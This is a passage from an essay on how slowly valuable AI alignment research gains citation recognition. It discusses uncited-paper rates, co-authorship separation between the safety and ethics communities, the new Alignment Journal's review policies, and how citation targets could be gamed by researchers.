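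A cluster of late citation rises can also reflect real recognition even if the papers weren't discovered separately. Kirchner and colleagues found that several alignment subfields emerged over time, and researchers in a new subfield may start citing several old papers together.

Never-cited works need the most care because they are the easiest to mistake for failures. Golosovsky (2020), in *Uncited papers are not unread*, modelled citations to physics, economics and mathematics papers from 1984 as random events whose rate changes over time. The model gave about the right share of uncited papers without treating them as a separate kind. In the simplest version of such a model, a paper with three expected citations has a 5% chance of getting none, and a paper with one expected citation has a 37% chance. A good paper on a topic with few researchers might therefore go uncited by bad luck. However,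 the model uses only citation data, so it doesn't support the title's claim that uncited papers were read.

The normal share of uncited papers also varies widely between collections. Besides the 1.5% for computer systems papers, Frachtenberg gives earlier estimates of 4% for biomedical science, 8% for chemistry and 11% for physics. Frachtenberg also quotes 44.8% for computer science as a whole, but this seems to be a misreading of Chakraborty and colleagues, whose figure was the share of papers with too few citations to classify. Some of those papers had several citations. Anyone studying alignment research should calculate the rate for their own collection, separately for conference papers, preprints and posts, before treating an uncited work as remarkable.

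### Safety and ethics as separate communities

Some evidence suggests that researchers in areas close to alignment form separate communities, which would make it harder for good ideas to spread. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They count technical work on keeping advanced systems under control as safety, and work on present harms such as social bias as ethics. They then studied co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two of the selected papers.

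The main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship links join two authors from the same community. This share measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. If co-authors paired up regardless of community, the share would be about 51%, given the sizes of the purely safety and purely ethics groups. Separation was weaker for links between papers that share an author, at 71.2%.

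The 83.1% figure may exaggerate the divide between safety and ethics. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had published on both topics. Roytburg and Miller also report rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which are consistent with the overall figure only if every link counted joins authors labelled safety or ethics. The calculation must therefore either omit authors who had published on both topics or assign each of them to one side. Omitting them would leave out the people who do the most to connect the two communities.

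The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, which Roytburg and Miller present as a sign that contact depends on a few people. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write papers with many others. Their figures on distance are better evidence of a divide, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

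These results don't measure delay, because the study contains no citation trajectories or dates of recognition. It also leaves out arXiv preprints, where many researchers first see new work. A safety researcher can read and cite an ethics paper in the week it appears without ever co-writing a paper with its authors. Roytburg and Miller themselves note that co-authorship doesn't capture this kind of influence.

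Their labels could still help a study of delay, because a researcher could apply the citation test to each work twice, once with citations from safety papers and once with citations from ethics papers. They point out that ethics research on transparency and safety research on interpretability both deal with models that people can't understand. If a valuable paper on that problem reached the top tenth by citations from ethics papers at age 1, but by citations from safety papers only at age 6, the five-year gap would be direct evidence of slow transfer.

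### What funders and reviewers could do with the estimates

These estimates are most useful for deciding how long to wait before judging a work. In the ten-work example, a funder who used the citation test two years after publication would see an estimated 30% of the valuable works recognised, rising to 47.5% after five years. At either age an unrecognised work could easily be valuable, so the funder would need to have someone read it.

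Judging every cohort after the same interval is fairer than judging them all on one date, which gives older papers more time to be cited. Figures on first citations give a rough idea of how long the interval should be. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) followed a group of Italian publications from 2001. By the end of 2003, 66.7% had at least one citation, and by the end of 2008, 77.8% did. So about six in seven of those cited by 2008 had their first citation within three calendar years. But a first citation is a much lower bar than the top tenth, and theoretical work is slower to be recognised, so it would be sensible to judge alignment cohorts at around age 3 and again at around age 8.

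The second round is a good time to reread neglected work. A funder could select 100 papers with few citations that once impressed somebody, such as a conference reviewer or a few forum commenters, and pay people to spend half an hour on each. At $200 an hour, this costs $10,000. The Alignment Journal estimates that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the exercise would pay for itself if it saved one group from repeating a forgotten result.

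Grant reviewers can use the estimates to decide how much weight to give citation counts. If most valuable works are still unrecognised two years after publication, a low citation count for an applicant's two-year-old paper is very weak evidence against it, and the reviewer's time is better spent reading the paper.

### What the Alignment Journal might change

The Alignment Journal is a new peer-reviewed journal for work on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI systems. In October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open for submissions, and its website listed four papers under review. Jess Riedel, who built the bibliographic database with Angelica Deibel, is one of the journal's managing editors.

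Some of its policies would make recognition easier to measure. Authors must post a preprint, which dates the work's first appearance, and published papers will have DOIs. The editors plan to give one or two retrospective awards, such as paper of the year, which would supply dated judgements for the second test. Awards given after about a year come too early to detect long delays, but the editors could repeat the exercise with ten-year-old papers.

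The published review summaries may matter more than the awards. A reviewer writes a few paragraphs on a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and identifies which readers would benefit from it. This could help the paper reach those readers sooner. Years later, researchers could also use the summary to check whether an expert had already seen the value of a neglected paper, which they can't learn from citation records. The Journal also welcomes negative results, which citation counts may undervalue.

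Its rule on value is less helpful for work ahead of its time. An accepted paper should be "the most valuable thing to read now" for at least some alignment researchers, and the editors say it isn't enough that a paper could be useful to someone at some time. A future sleeping beauty may well fail this test. The phrase "at least some" helps specialised papers pass, but someone still has to recognise a paper's value in the year it is written.

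Reviewers may also disagree more about a paper's value than about its correctness. Krummel (2026), in *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, tested a form of peer review in which scientists score quality and impact separately. Across 162 reviews, scores were more consistent for quality than for impact. This was a pilot outside alignment, but it suggests that acceptance by the Journal will be better evidence that a paper is sound than that it is important.

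Some alignment researchers doubt that peer review is worth much even as feedback. A commenter on an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, who had a few physics publications, said that the only useful comment from a reviewer had been about a typo. The new Journal plans to pay reviewers a suggested rate of roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, in the hope of getting more careful reviews.

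Researchers could also use the Journal's submissions to estimate how many valuable papers its reviewers turn away. The Journal lists submissions publicly once they pass an initial screening, so outsiders will be able to work out which ones it never published, and these will still exist as preprints. Some years later, a panel that doesn't know the decisions could judge all the submissions. Citations alone would be a poor measure of value here, because publication in the Journal brings readers.

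However, the Journal covers only part of the field. For now it is unlikely to review work on AI ethics or governance, so it won't do much to connect the two communities in Roytburg and Miller's study. It also declines benchmark papers, and interpretability results that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. If its awards count towards the judgement test, lags may appear to shorten after 2026 simply because papers have an extra chance to be judged. Comparisons between older and newer cohorts should use only the kinds of judgement available to both.

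### How citation targets would distort the measure

Recognition lags are informative only while authors have little reason to influence them. If a funder rewarded researchers whose papers reached the top tenth by citations within three years, some would pursue citations directly, and their papers would displace others because the number of places is fixed.

Suppose the last five places in a cohort's top ten belong to papers with 12 citations each. Five other authors, each with a paper that has 9 citations, agree that each will write one new paper citing the other four's existing papers. Their existing papers now have 13 citations each and take the last five places. Removing self-citations doesn't help, since nobody cited their own work. If two of the displaced papers are valuable, their lags will grow although no reader has changed their mind about them. A researcher could look for groups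 that cite one another unusually often, but honest collaborators in a small subfield do this too.

Authors could also shorten the measured lag by posting their work later. The lag runs from first public appearance, so a group could circulate a draft privately for a year and post it once enough colleagues were ready to cite it. Everyone else would see the work a year later.

The worst distortion might be that a three-year target gives researchers a reason to avoid theoretical problems whose papers take longer to catch on. As they moved to topics that catch on sooner, the average lag would fall. The field would appear to be getting better at recognising good work, but the lag would have fallen because it was producing less of the work that takes longer to recognise.

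One response to gaming is to change the rules whenever people learn to exploit them. According to the Alignment Journal's plans for paying reviewers, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has repeatedly adjusted its reputation system for this reason. That works for a website, but a study of recognition has to apply the same test for many years, or its cohorts can't be compared. Funders who want reliable estimates would do better to use them only for whole cohorts, never to reward a particular author or paper.
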